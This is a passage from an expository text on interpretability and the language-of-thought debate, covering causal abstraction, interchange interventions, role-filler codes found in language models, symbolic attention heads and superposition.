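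McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of LoTs*, reply that such a list can be used in two incompatible ways. The properties may be signs of an underlying mechanism, as a bird's markings are signs of its species. Two systems could then have all six properties although only one was a language of thought, just as two birds of different species can have the same markings. Alternatively, a language of thought may be nothing more than a system with these properties. In that case, a network with the properties has a language of thought, and connectionist and symbolic accounts no longer compete.

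McGrath and colleagues argue that anyone who treats the properties as signs of an underlying mechanism has to describe that mechanism, which Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not do. Showing that the properties tend to occur together is also not enough, because some of them depend on others. For instance, a system with logical operators can be expected to draw many kinds of inference, so finding both is weak evidence of a hidden common cause.

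The choice also affects what to conclude from the success of networks. Griffiths and colleagues discuss three properties, including the ability to build new thoughts from simpler elements, that researchers have traditionally treated as evidence of symbol processing and that networks now display. If such properties make something a symbol system, implementationalism is true of these networks almost by definition. If they are only signs of a symbol system, either the networks contain the underlying mechanism or the signs are unreliable, and researchers have to look inside the networks to find out which.

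To distinguish implementing a symbol system from approximating one, researchers need a definition of the mechanism that refers to more than behaviour. Fodor and McLaughlin's definition requires constituents to be physically present, but this excludes codes whose parts have effects without being written out separately. A more permissive definition considers only causes and effects, so that a network implements a procedure if changing the network's internal states has the same effects as changing the corresponding steps of the procedure. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction.

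### Swapping a part between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it first stores S = a + b and then adds c. The network outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6), but any correct method of addition would give these results. To test the hypothesis, the researcher records the activity of the part that may hold S while the network runs on (4, 5, 6), then inserts that activity into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, S changes from 3 to 9 while c stays at 3, so the output should be 12.

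An output of 12 would be striking, since neither set of numbers adds up to 12. But it would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would also be 12 if the part held b + c or a + c. A further swap, with activity from a run on (2, 7, 1), distinguishes these possibilities:

| What the part holds | Output with activity from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activity from (2, 7, 1) |
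|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 5 |
| a alone | 9 | 7 |
| b alone | 9 | 11 |
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| all three numbers | 15 | 10 |

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that, on mainstream philosophical theories, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, affects behaviour in a relevant way, and can be wrong. A probe tests only whether the state carries information. A successful swap also shows that the state affects the answer, and it makes the state wrong in a controlled way, since the network proceeds as if 1 + 2 were 9.

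S does not need a unit of its own. Suppose that the network has two internal units with the activities

h₁ = (a + b) + 2c and h₂ = 2(a + b) − c,

and that its output is 0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂, which equals a + b + c. The activities are (9, 3) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (21, 12) for (4, 5, 6). Swapping only the first unit's activity gives an output of 13.2, and swapping only the second gives 7.8, so neither unit holds S. But (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 always equals S, and (2h₁ − h₂)/5 always equals c. The researcher can use these formulas to translate both runs into values of S and c, combine the new S of 9 with the old c of 3, and translate back. The activities become (15, 15), and the output is 12.

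Researchers do not usually know the right translation beforehand. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method for learning it, called distributed alignment search. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the translation, or mapping, so that the network's outputs after swaps match those of the hypothesised procedure as closely as possible.

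Causal abstraction defines "implements" precisely. A network implements a procedure if there is a mapping from its internal states to the procedure's variables under which matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. This fits Smolensky's idea of implementation, in which the higher-level account must be exact, not just a good approximation.

### What the score measures

A large network allows far too many swaps to test them all. Researchers therefore test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

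accuracy = swaps in which the network gives the predicted output / all swaps tested.

If the network gives the predicted sum in 870 of 1,000 swaps, it scores 0.87. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a perfect match requires a score of 1 over all possible interventions. A score of 1 on a sample only estimates the score over all of them.

No single score makes a partial match good enough. A score of 0.6 is poor on a task with two equally common answers, where guessing scores about 0.5, but it would be far above chance on a task with hundreds of possible sums. Sutter and colleagues also compare the score with the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A network that often adds wrongly is unlikely to match a perfect adding procedure after every swap.

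The failed swaps can be more informative than the score. If they all involve large numbers, the network may use a different procedure for large numbers. If the output is usually 11 or 13 when the prediction is 12, the part may hold a noisy version of S, as a limitivist would expect. Or the researcher may have found only some of the units that hold S. The score does not distinguish these cases, because 13 and 500 both count as failures.

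Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network computes a + b as a step. If a part held a and b separately, inserting its activity from another run would also give the predicted sum every time, and the network might simply add all three numbers at the end. The two-unit network above does compute a + b, because its internal activities are the same whether a and b are 4 and 5 or 5 and 4.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

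When a part holds a and b separately, the mapping adds them for the network. If every input produces a different pattern of activity in a layer, a more flexible mapping could in effect identify the input, compute the value of any variable in the procedure, and choose a new pattern that makes the network give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If a network solves a task, then any procedure that solves the same task matches the network perfectly under some mapping, given four further assumptions. Each layer must have a different state for every input and, for every possible output, some state that can produce it. The possible inputs must be listable, and the network must have room for the steps of the procedure in the right order.

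This result does not apply to the two-unit network, because its layer discards information. The layer's activities are the same for (4, 5, 6) and (5, 4, 6), but b + c is 11 for the first and 10 for the second, so no mapping can recover b + c from them. Larger networks may discard no information. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly has a different state for every input, at least if its numbers have unlimited precision.

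They also trained flexible mappings, themselves neural networks, on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, two people such as Juana and Kristi appear in a sentence, then Kristi gives something to someone, and the model has to predict "Juana". The hypothesised procedure first determines the order in which the names recur and then uses that order to pick the answer. With a flexible mapping, models of every size matched this procedure perfectly before any training. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout. These results go beyond the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task.

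Flexible mappings can also remove apparent evidence about where a network stores something. In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of items and judged whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear mappings, which use only weighted sums, the result for each pair seemed much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With flexible mappings, this difference vanished. One procedure, which began by copying the first item, scored only about 50 per cent with every mapping tried. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible mapping was too small for this procedure, so a perfect mapping may exist but be hard to learn.

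The most common remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This worked fairly well on the task with names, where the linear score rose along with the largest model's performance and came close to 1 only after full training. But the restriction assumes that networks code variables linearly, and there is evidence that some do not, in which case a linear mapping would miss a variable that the network uses. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even they may perform part of the computation attributed to the network.

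Researchers can also test the mapping on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names that were not in the mapping's training data, it scored low. This is a strong test, because if the network itself represents the order of any two names, a mapping that captures this variable should work for new names too. Success on new examples that resemble the old ones is weaker evidence, since flexible mappings achieved this in the other experiments.

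Another remedy is to prefer simple mappings and report how the score changes as they become more complex. As the largest model learned the task, simpler and simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score, which suggests that the network was now doing computation that the mapping had done before. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. Researchers who used probes had the same problem and never agreed on a solution. It seems sensible at least to try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network, where a high score must be due to the mapping.

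### Several procedures for one network

Keeping the mapping simple does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two internal layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was so small that they could check every candidate part. They tested two procedures:

- Find out whether at least one input is true and whether the inputs are not both true, then check that both conditions hold.
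- Find out whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, then check that one of these conditions holds.

The two procedures always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are true, for example, one of the two conditions holds in the first procedure and neither does in the second. Both procedures still scored 1. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings between these two procedures and parts of the network, so neither the procedure nor its location was unique.

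They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, and 25 different explanations in terms of logical operations that fitted the activity exactly.

"Exclusive or" probably makes the problem look worse than it often is, because it has only four basic inputs, which leaves few ways to tell procedures apart. In the adding example, a better choice of numbers ruled out several rival procedures. But larger networks have many more parts and possible procedures, and nobody can check them all.

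### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply of accepting any explanation that predicts what a network will do or lets people control it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the right way to divide a network into parts depends on the purpose, a view Kästner and Crook share. Researchers who want to control a network's outputs may need to divide it differently from those who want to detect deception.

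This answer works well when explanations differ in level or purpose. It does not fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who held both fixed and still found procedures with conflicting steps. Either procedure can be used to predict the network's answers, but the two may give different predictions about what would happen after damage to a particular unit. If they do, at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong.

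For the dispute about symbols, non-uniqueness is a smaller problem than mappings complex enough to supply the procedure themselves. A network can implement two procedures at once, just as a single unit can both compare a sum with a threshold and compute the logical "and". An implementationalist therefore needs only one symbolic procedure that fits, as long as the mapping is too simple to supply it. But if a procedure without symbols fits equally well, an eliminativist can say that the symbolic one is dispensable. The implementationalist would then have to find something that only the symbolic procedure predicts, such as how the network will treat a new combination of familiar parts.

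## Symbol-like mechanisms found in trained networks

To test whether a network codes its inputs as fillers and roles, researchers can replace the vectors it computes with ones calculated from Smolensky's tensor product formula and see whether the network still gives the right answers. McCoy and colleagues did this with networks ranging from small ones that rearrange letters to large language models. Other researchers have traced symbol-like steps through a model's attention heads and varied the training to find out what produces those steps.

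### A network that reverses lists

The simplest case is a network that reverses lists of one to six letters, so that K T B becomes B T K. Its encoder reads the letters in turn and compresses them into a vector of 64 numbers. Its decoder receives only this vector and writes out the reversed list. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies from different random starting weights, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. The vector must therefore record each letter and its position, but the design does not determine how.

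They investigated the code in four steps:

1. They took the letters as the fillers and guessed what the roles might be.
2. They gave each filler and each role a vector of 20 numbers, combined these with the formula, and used a matrix to reduce the result from 400 numbers to 64.
3. They adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors and the matrix until the calculated vectors came as close as possible to the encoder's. The reversing network itself did not change.
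4. They gave the decoder calculated vectors for new lists and counted how often it wrote out the whole reversed list correctly.

They tried five guesses about the roles. For the list K T B R, with # marking the edge of the list, the roles would be:

| Role scheme | K | T | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
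| From both ends | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | between # and T | between K and B | between T and R | between B and # |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

When roles were counted from both ends, the decoder produced the correct list at least 99.98 per cent of the time for each of the ten copies. Counting from the right worked nearly as well, but counting from the left worked poorly, even though it specifies the list just as completely.

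Each scheme makes a definite prediction about the vectors, so even a reasonable scheme can fail. If roles are numbered from the left, K has the same role in "K T" and "K T B", so replacing K with V must change the vector by the same amount in both lists. If roles are numbered from the right, K is second from the end in "K T" and third in "K T B", so the two changes can differ. The network's vectors fit numbering from the right, which makes sense because the network has to write the last letter first.

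The bag-of-words scheme, which records which letters are present but not their order, is a control. It failed badly on this network, but it worked fairly well when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. The formula therefore does not detect order regardless of whether a network uses it. Having more numbers to adjust does not alone explain its success either, since the neighbour scheme has 729 possible roles and did worse than counting from both ends, which has 21.

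The result also held for other designs and tasks. Roles counted from both ends gave an average accuracy of at least 97.3 per cent for each of four kinds of network on each of three tasks: copying, reversing, and taking letters alternately from the two ends.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

Reversing a list is a very simple task, so McCoy and colleagues also examined GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks: short sums, syllogisms, predicting what a few lines of Python would return, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. At every layer, they replaced all the token vectors that differed from one problem to the next, then let the model write its answer.

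The most successful formula assumed that each token's vector records that token and every token before it, so each role specifies both where a word occurs and where it is recorded. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, recorded at the object noun". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Formulas in which each vector recorded only its own token did worse, so the model seems to combine several words in one vector. On the three grammar tasks, however, roles based only on word order did almost as well as grammatical ones.

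After the substitution, GPT-OSS still has to do the calculation from the substituted vectors. Solving 7 + −6 × 3 requires multiplying −6 by 3, and the formula cannot supply −18 because it only adds up a separate contribution from each token. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about how the model represents a problem than about how it solves it.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the parts of its vectors separately, which replacing whole vectors does not show. They subtracted the calculated contribution of one filler in its role and added another. In one kind of edit, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should have changed the model's answer from −14 to −34. This kind of edit worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95 per cent of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, the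 average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

Editing only the vectors at a word's own position worked almost as well for changing the word's identity. Moving a word to a new role usually required editing the vectors of other tokens too. The model thus seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's position, while spreading information about structure across the sentence.

Since word order alone fitted the grammar tasks so well, the edits might have worked by changing a word's position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, moving "popular" to the librarian shifts it from fifth place to eighth, but changes its grammatical role differently. If only word order mattered, an edit calculated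 for one sentence should also work on the other. Edits applied to matching sentences worked at least 94 per cent of the time. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 worked no more than 7 per cent of the time, though the highest success rate was 61 per cent. This is good evidence that the edits change grammatical roles, with some influence from word order in sentences that contain relative clauses.

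### Pairings left out of the fitting

McCoy and colleagues wanted to rule out a list of unrelated vectors, one for each pairing of filler and role, so they left certain pairings, such as C in third place, out when they fitted the formula. If the vectors were unrelated, the best strategy would be to place the familiar letters correctly and guess where the others go. With n unfamiliar pairings, there are n! ways to arrange them, so the guess would be right 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three pairings.

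They checked this reasoning on two networks built for the purpose, one that used the tensor product formula and one that used a random vector for each pairing. When the test lists contained only familiar pairings, the fitted formula worked well on both networks, which confirms that a close fit alone is weak evidence that a network uses the formula. With unfamiliar pairings, the fitted formula worked only on the network that used the tensor product formula.

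The fitted formula did far better than guessing in almost all the trained networks, but arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception. In the trials used to tune the method, with two unfamiliar pairings, the formula succeeded 43 per cent of the time on arithmetic, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and at least 94 per cent of the time on the other five tasks. GPT-OSS may therefore represent arithmetic with a code closer to a list of separate cases, despite the small gap that arithmetic showed earlier, or the roles chosen for arithmetic may have been wrong.

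The network's training data included the pairings that were withheld from the formula. The test therefore shows that related pairings have related vectors, not that the network can handle a pairing it was never trained on. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often fail on new pairings. In an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Perhaps this is because training organises only the vectors for the combinations it covers. If so, a network could have the recurring parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn required and still lack the systematic abilities that those parts were supposed to explain.

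### What the formula leaves out

The formula captures only part of what is in a language model's vectors. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to the vectors for simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in networks designed to encode whole sentences. For ordinary language models, they report only that it accounted for more than 60 per cent.

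The formula seems to capture the part of the activity that matters for some behaviour. In one test, a model had to complete "the student will be seen by the" with the person who saw the student in the previous sentence. Inserting activity from a run with a different person changes the answer. Zhang and McCoy calculated the change in activity from the formula instead of using a second run. In three models, the effects of this calculated change at each layer and position correlated with those of the ordinary swap at above 0.999. They also used one fitted formula to build probes about as accurate as specially trained ones.

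Zhang and McCoy take these results to mean that several methods for studying networks work because the networks use role-filler codes. The argument is weaker for some methods than for others. A swap between two sentences with different subjects would have the same effect even if "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject" had unrelated vectors, because everything else in the two sentences cancels out. The success of the probes is stronger evidence, because the probes for subjects and objects shared a single set of word vectors. In an exploratory test, the formula also held for pairings that weren't used to fit it.

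Surprisingly, a sentence can be easier to reconstruct from the formula's vectors, which leave out some of what is in the model's own. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues looked at the full stop after a sentence, where a language model can gather information about everything before it. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences, word for word, from the model's vector for the full stop. The decoder got 71 per cent of the sentences exactly right from the middle-layer vectors of GPT-OSS and 96 per cent from vectors calculated with the formula, even though it had been trained only on the model's vectors.

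The code for "cats chase dogs" from the earlier example shows how this can happen. The exact code has the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), and unbinding the subject gives (1, 2), or "cats". Suppose the network's own vector differs slightly, with the rows (4.6, −1.2) and (2.4, 1.4). Unbinding now gives (1.7, 1.9), which is closer to "mice" at (2, 2), so a decoder that picks the nearest word gets the subject wrong. If such deviations vary from sentence to sentence, fitting the formula to thousands of sentences mostly averages them out. The formula then supplies the exact code, and the decoder answers correctly because it has learned to recognize that pattern despite the noise.

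McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, read this as support for limitivism. They argue that the decoder must have learned the symbolic pattern from the model's vectors, so the pattern is really there, but the model realises it imperfectly. They also point to the edits, which usually worked but failed about a tenth of the time.

The interpretation is plausible, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The formula starts from the correct words and roles, so it can restore information that the model has lost or never stored clearly. The model's deviations from the formula may also be useful to the model, which has to predict what comes next, even if they are noise for a decoder that only reconstructs sentences. They could then belong to some other part of the mechanism rather than being errors in a symbolic code. McCoy and colleagues suggest that deviations from exact symbols may help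 networks deal with the less regular parts of language.

The method is also limited because the researchers chose the roles by hand, using their knowledge of each task. A good fit shows that the formula contains the information the network uses, but the network may use a simpler set of roles. Plate's convolution codes and similar schemes are special cases of the formula once it includes a matrix, so a good fit does not distinguish between them. The method does not explain how a network produces its vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than how it grows.

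### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at the processing itself. They studied Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta, on a task with two rules. Under the rule ABA, the third word of a group repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The model receives two complete groups and has to finish another:

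lamp road lamp, fish wine fish, cold tree …

The right answer is "cold". The words are random and no word appears in more than one group, so familiar phrases cannot help. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns with seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols. Llama3-70B gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that three kinds of attention head carry out most of the computation. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" operate at the third word of each complete group. At the second "lamp", such a head attends mostly to the first "lamp", because the words match. An attention head uses one set of weights to score positions and another to determine what information to copy from them. Symbol abstraction heads look for a matching word, but they mainly copy that word's position within its group. The vector at the second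 "lamp" thus gains a marker for "same as the first word", which Yang and colleagues call the variable A.

In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" operate at the end of the text, where the model produces the next word. They attend to the third word of each complete group, find A both times, and predict that A comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" use this prediction to attend to the first word of the unfinished group and bring forward "cold". Programmers call this last step dereferencing, which means using a variable to look up its current value. Pinker and Prince complained that the 1986 past-tense network had no variable for "the stem, whatever it is", and these heads appear to supply something like one.

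To test this account, Yang and colleagues swapped activity between runs such as these:

| Rule | Complete groups | Unfinished group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp road lamp, fish wine fish | cold tree | cold |
| ABB | road lamp lamp, wine fish fish | tree cold | cold |

Both runs have the same third word in each complete group and the same right answer, but the variable is A in one and B in the other. If a head carries the variable, inserting its activity from the ABB run into the ABA run should make the model choose "tree", the second word of "cold tree". A head that carried only the word "cold" would not have this effect. As the account predicts, the swaps shifted the model towards "tree" when made in the early layers at the third words and in the middle layers at the end of the text. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and exchanged only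 the two words of the unfinished group. This had its effect in later layers.

They then removed heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects in the swaps. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds. When they instead removed the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after they had removed nearly all of them. The model therefore depends on the heads with the largest effects for this task and has no good substitute for them.

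The variables are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts. The heads that handle variables produced similar outputs mainly when the variable was the same, but also, to a lesser extent, when the word was the same. A pure symbol for A would be identical whatever word it stood for. The researchers conclude that the model carries out an approximate version of the procedure. They also suggest, but did not test, that the traces of word identity might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

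The swaps and removals are good evidence that the three steps take place. It is less clear whether the marker passed between them counts as a variable. With two rules, it only has to distinguish "repeat the first word" from "repeat the second", which a simple switch could do. A variable in a programming language can take any value and be used in many operations, and this task does not show whether the model's marker can. There is some evidence that the middle heads have a wider use. They are largely the same heads that other researchers had found to produce "function vectors", which summarise the task that a prompt demonstrates. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, compared with only 0.13 for ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it.

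### Varied data and the origin of the mechanisms

Nobody designed Llama3-70B to contain variables, so either the transformer design or something in the training data favours them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, separated these possibilities by training networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. Webb also co-authored the Llama3-70B study.

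Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished group in separate sets of directions, one for A and one for B, then rotated these according to the rule to move the right word to where the last layer could read it.

Li and Webb measured how much a network relies on an abstract marker for the rule. They averaged its activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, and separately over many ABB prompts. They then subtracted the ABA average from the activity on a new ABA prompt and added the ABB average. For new ABB prompts, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other rule's answer. The averages come from prompts with many different words, so swapping them should change the answer on a new prompt only if the network marks the rule in much the same way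 whatever the words are.

The flip rate rose sharply as the training data became more varied:

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Words that appeared in only one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |
| Size of vocabulary, with two rules | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

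The low rate with 200 examples is not very informative, because those networks had not learned to generalize beyond their training examples. When each word appears in only one role, with "lamp" always as A and "road" always as B, a network can learn which word plays which part and ignore the pattern. Networks trained on such data still did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with a large vocabulary still answered correctly. Varied data therefore affected the networks' performance as well as what the researchers found inside them.

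Changing the architecture made little difference. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, such as the separate weights for scoring positions and for bringing information forward. Two of the three altered designs still had a flip rate of 100 per cent, and the other averaged about 90 per cent. They then trained a plain network without attention, which received the vectors for all the words side by side. It reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

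A different task gave similar results. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to answer "tall", which requires linking each name to its description. A transformer and a network without attention both had flip rates of 100 per cent. When words always appeared in the same role, the transformer's rate fell to 44 per cent.

Chalmers thought connectionists still had to explain why normal development produces systematic networks. Li and Webb offer part of an answer, since their networks reliably developed the mechanism when the training data was varied enough, whatever the architecture. But the networks were small, they were trained only on these patterns, and the one without attention could accept only short texts because it had a fixed set of input positions. We therefore can't safely conclude that architecture matters little for language in general. McCoy and colleagues add that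 language models receive vastly more text than any child hears, so people might still need a built-in disposition towards symbols to learn as much from so little.

The perfect score of the network without attention also raises a doubt about the measure, because very different mechanisms may produce the same flip rate. Li and Webb do not know how that network carries out the task. A high flip rate shows that it marks the rule in a way that affects its answer and does not depend on particular words, but a switch between two positions would do the same. McGrath and colleagues' warning about treating properties as signs of a symbol system therefore applies here.

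### Consequences for the three positions

McCoy and colleagues planned their edits to GPT-OSS from the symbolic description, and nine out of ten had the predicted effect. On the tasks they used, this makes it hard to dismiss the description as a coincidence, as an eliminativist would. An eliminativist can still object that the tasks favour symbols. A short conventional program could do all of them perfectly, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, while most ordinary uses of language are only partly regular. Nobody has yet run the same tests on these partly regular uses.

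One can also accept the findings but deny that they vindicate the classical view. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay in defence of connectionism, argues that people learn classical symbol manipulation with effort rather than being born with it, and that both people and networks can internalise approximations of external symbol systems, such as programs, by using them. On this view, a connectionist should expect to find approximate symbols in a model trained on text and code. Yang and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that abstract reasoning needs some kind of symbol processing, but think networks can learn it without having it built in.

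Choosing between implementationalism and limitivism is harder. The failed edits and the traces of word identity suggest that these networks are not exact symbol systems. But an implementationalist could blame the failures on the researchers' choice of roles, or on slight errors in the fitted vectors. If so, better roles should remove most of the failures, whereas some should remain if limitivism is right, especially when two fillers or roles have similar vectors. McCoy and colleagues leave the nature of the deviations to future work and do not commit to any particular limit that networks approach.

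With a vocabulary of 50 words, Li and Webb's 12-layer transformer reached 95 per cent accuracy while its flip rate was still zero. The flip rate rose steeply only after about six and a half times as much training. A much smaller, two-layer transformer already had a flip rate of 96 per cent when it mastered the task. Li and Webb think that the larger network had enough capacity to rely on statistical patterns at first, while the smaller one did not. If so, the larger network first solved the task in some other way and later switched to the symbolic mechanism, rather than gradually refining a noisy version of it, which is what limitivism most naturally suggests. An eliminativist could therefore have been right about the larger network early in training and wrong by the end.

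## Distributed and geometric mechanisms

The researchers who found fillers, roles and variables in trained networks started from a symbolic description and measured how well the networks fitted it. Connectionists prefer to start from the continuously varying numbers inside a network and describe mechanisms in terms of patterns, directions and angles. For some tasks this gives a better account than symbols do, even when the network never makes a mistake.

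### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, each unit stands for one item, so anyone who knows what each unit stands for can see what the network is representing. A distributed code represents each item as a pattern over many units. Ten units that are either on or off can code ten items locally, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 items as patterns. Distributed codes also help a network generalise. If the patterns for tea and coffee share most of their active units, much of what the network learns about tea will apply to coffee, because learning changes connections that both patterns use.

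Some networks come close to local coding. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an image-generating network in which no single unit was responsible for trees, but switching off twenty units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on certain other units made the network draw extra doors, but only where a door made sense given the rest of the picture, so not in the sky.

Smolensky used a cup of coffee to show how distributed coding changes the idea of a constituent. Suppose that each unit stands for a small property, and compare a cup that has coffee in it with one that does not:

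| Unit | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Curved porcelain surface | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finger-sized handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup. The same subtraction for a can of coffee would leave something like brown granules touching metal, and for a coffee tree, beans on branches. Smolensky concluded that the word "coffee" is an approximate name for a family of overlapping patterns, none of which recurs in all these cases.

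In a symbol system, by contrast, the token for coffee is the same everywhere, and the system needs further rules to work out that coffee in a cup is usually hot. In Smolensky's network, the pattern for coffee in a cup already includes the heat, so the network can respond to it directly. But a conclusion about coffee in general, such as that it contains caffeine, carries over from cups to cans only as far as the two patterns overlap. Fodor and Pylyshyn had this worry about words whose representations vary with context.

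Smolensky chose these properties by hand, so the example shows what a network could do but doesn't establish that trained networks do it. Transformers combine the two approaches, since the vector for "coffee" starts out the same in every sentence and is then updated with information from its context.

### Features as directions

Each property in the coffee example has its own unit, but a network can also spread a property over several units. Suppose two units code "hot" as (1, 1) and "sweet" as (1, −1). A hot, sweet drink then produces the activity (2, 0). Half the sum of these two numbers is the amount of heat, and half their difference is the amount of sweetness. Researchers call a property encoded by a network a feature, and they call (1, 1) the direction of the feature "hot". Both units respond to both features, even though there are as many units as features.

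A network can also encode more features than it has units. Let "hot" be (1, 0), "sweet" (−0.5, 0.87) and "bitter" (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions spaced evenly around a circle. To score a feature, multiply the activity by the feature's direction, number by number, and add up the results:

| Features present | Activity | Score for hot | Score for sweet | Score for bitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
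| Hot | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hot and sweet | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.25 identifies any one or two features correctly, but if all three are present they cancel out, giving the same result as when none is present. A network with hundreds of units can have far more directions than units that are nearly at right angles to one another, like Smolensky's random role vectors. It can therefore represent many more features than it has units, as long as few of them are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

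In the packed code, the first unit responds positively to "hot" and negatively to both "sweet" and "bitter". Someone who studied this unit alone would find an odd mixture. Many researchers came to see the units of trained networks, usually called neurons, in the same way. Anthropic (2023) held that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the recent review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) still present superposition as the reason single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Researchers who accept this view often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions and rewrite the original network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

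### The dispute over mixed neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had earlier traced the curve detectors in an image network, challenged the standard view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argued that the field had misread its most famous evidence, including examples Cammarata had helped publish. One of these seemed to show an image network spreading a car feature over several dog neurons and recovering it later. Cammarata re-examined the example and found that nothing later in the network recovers the feature.

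Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If lack of room caused superposition, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things instead.

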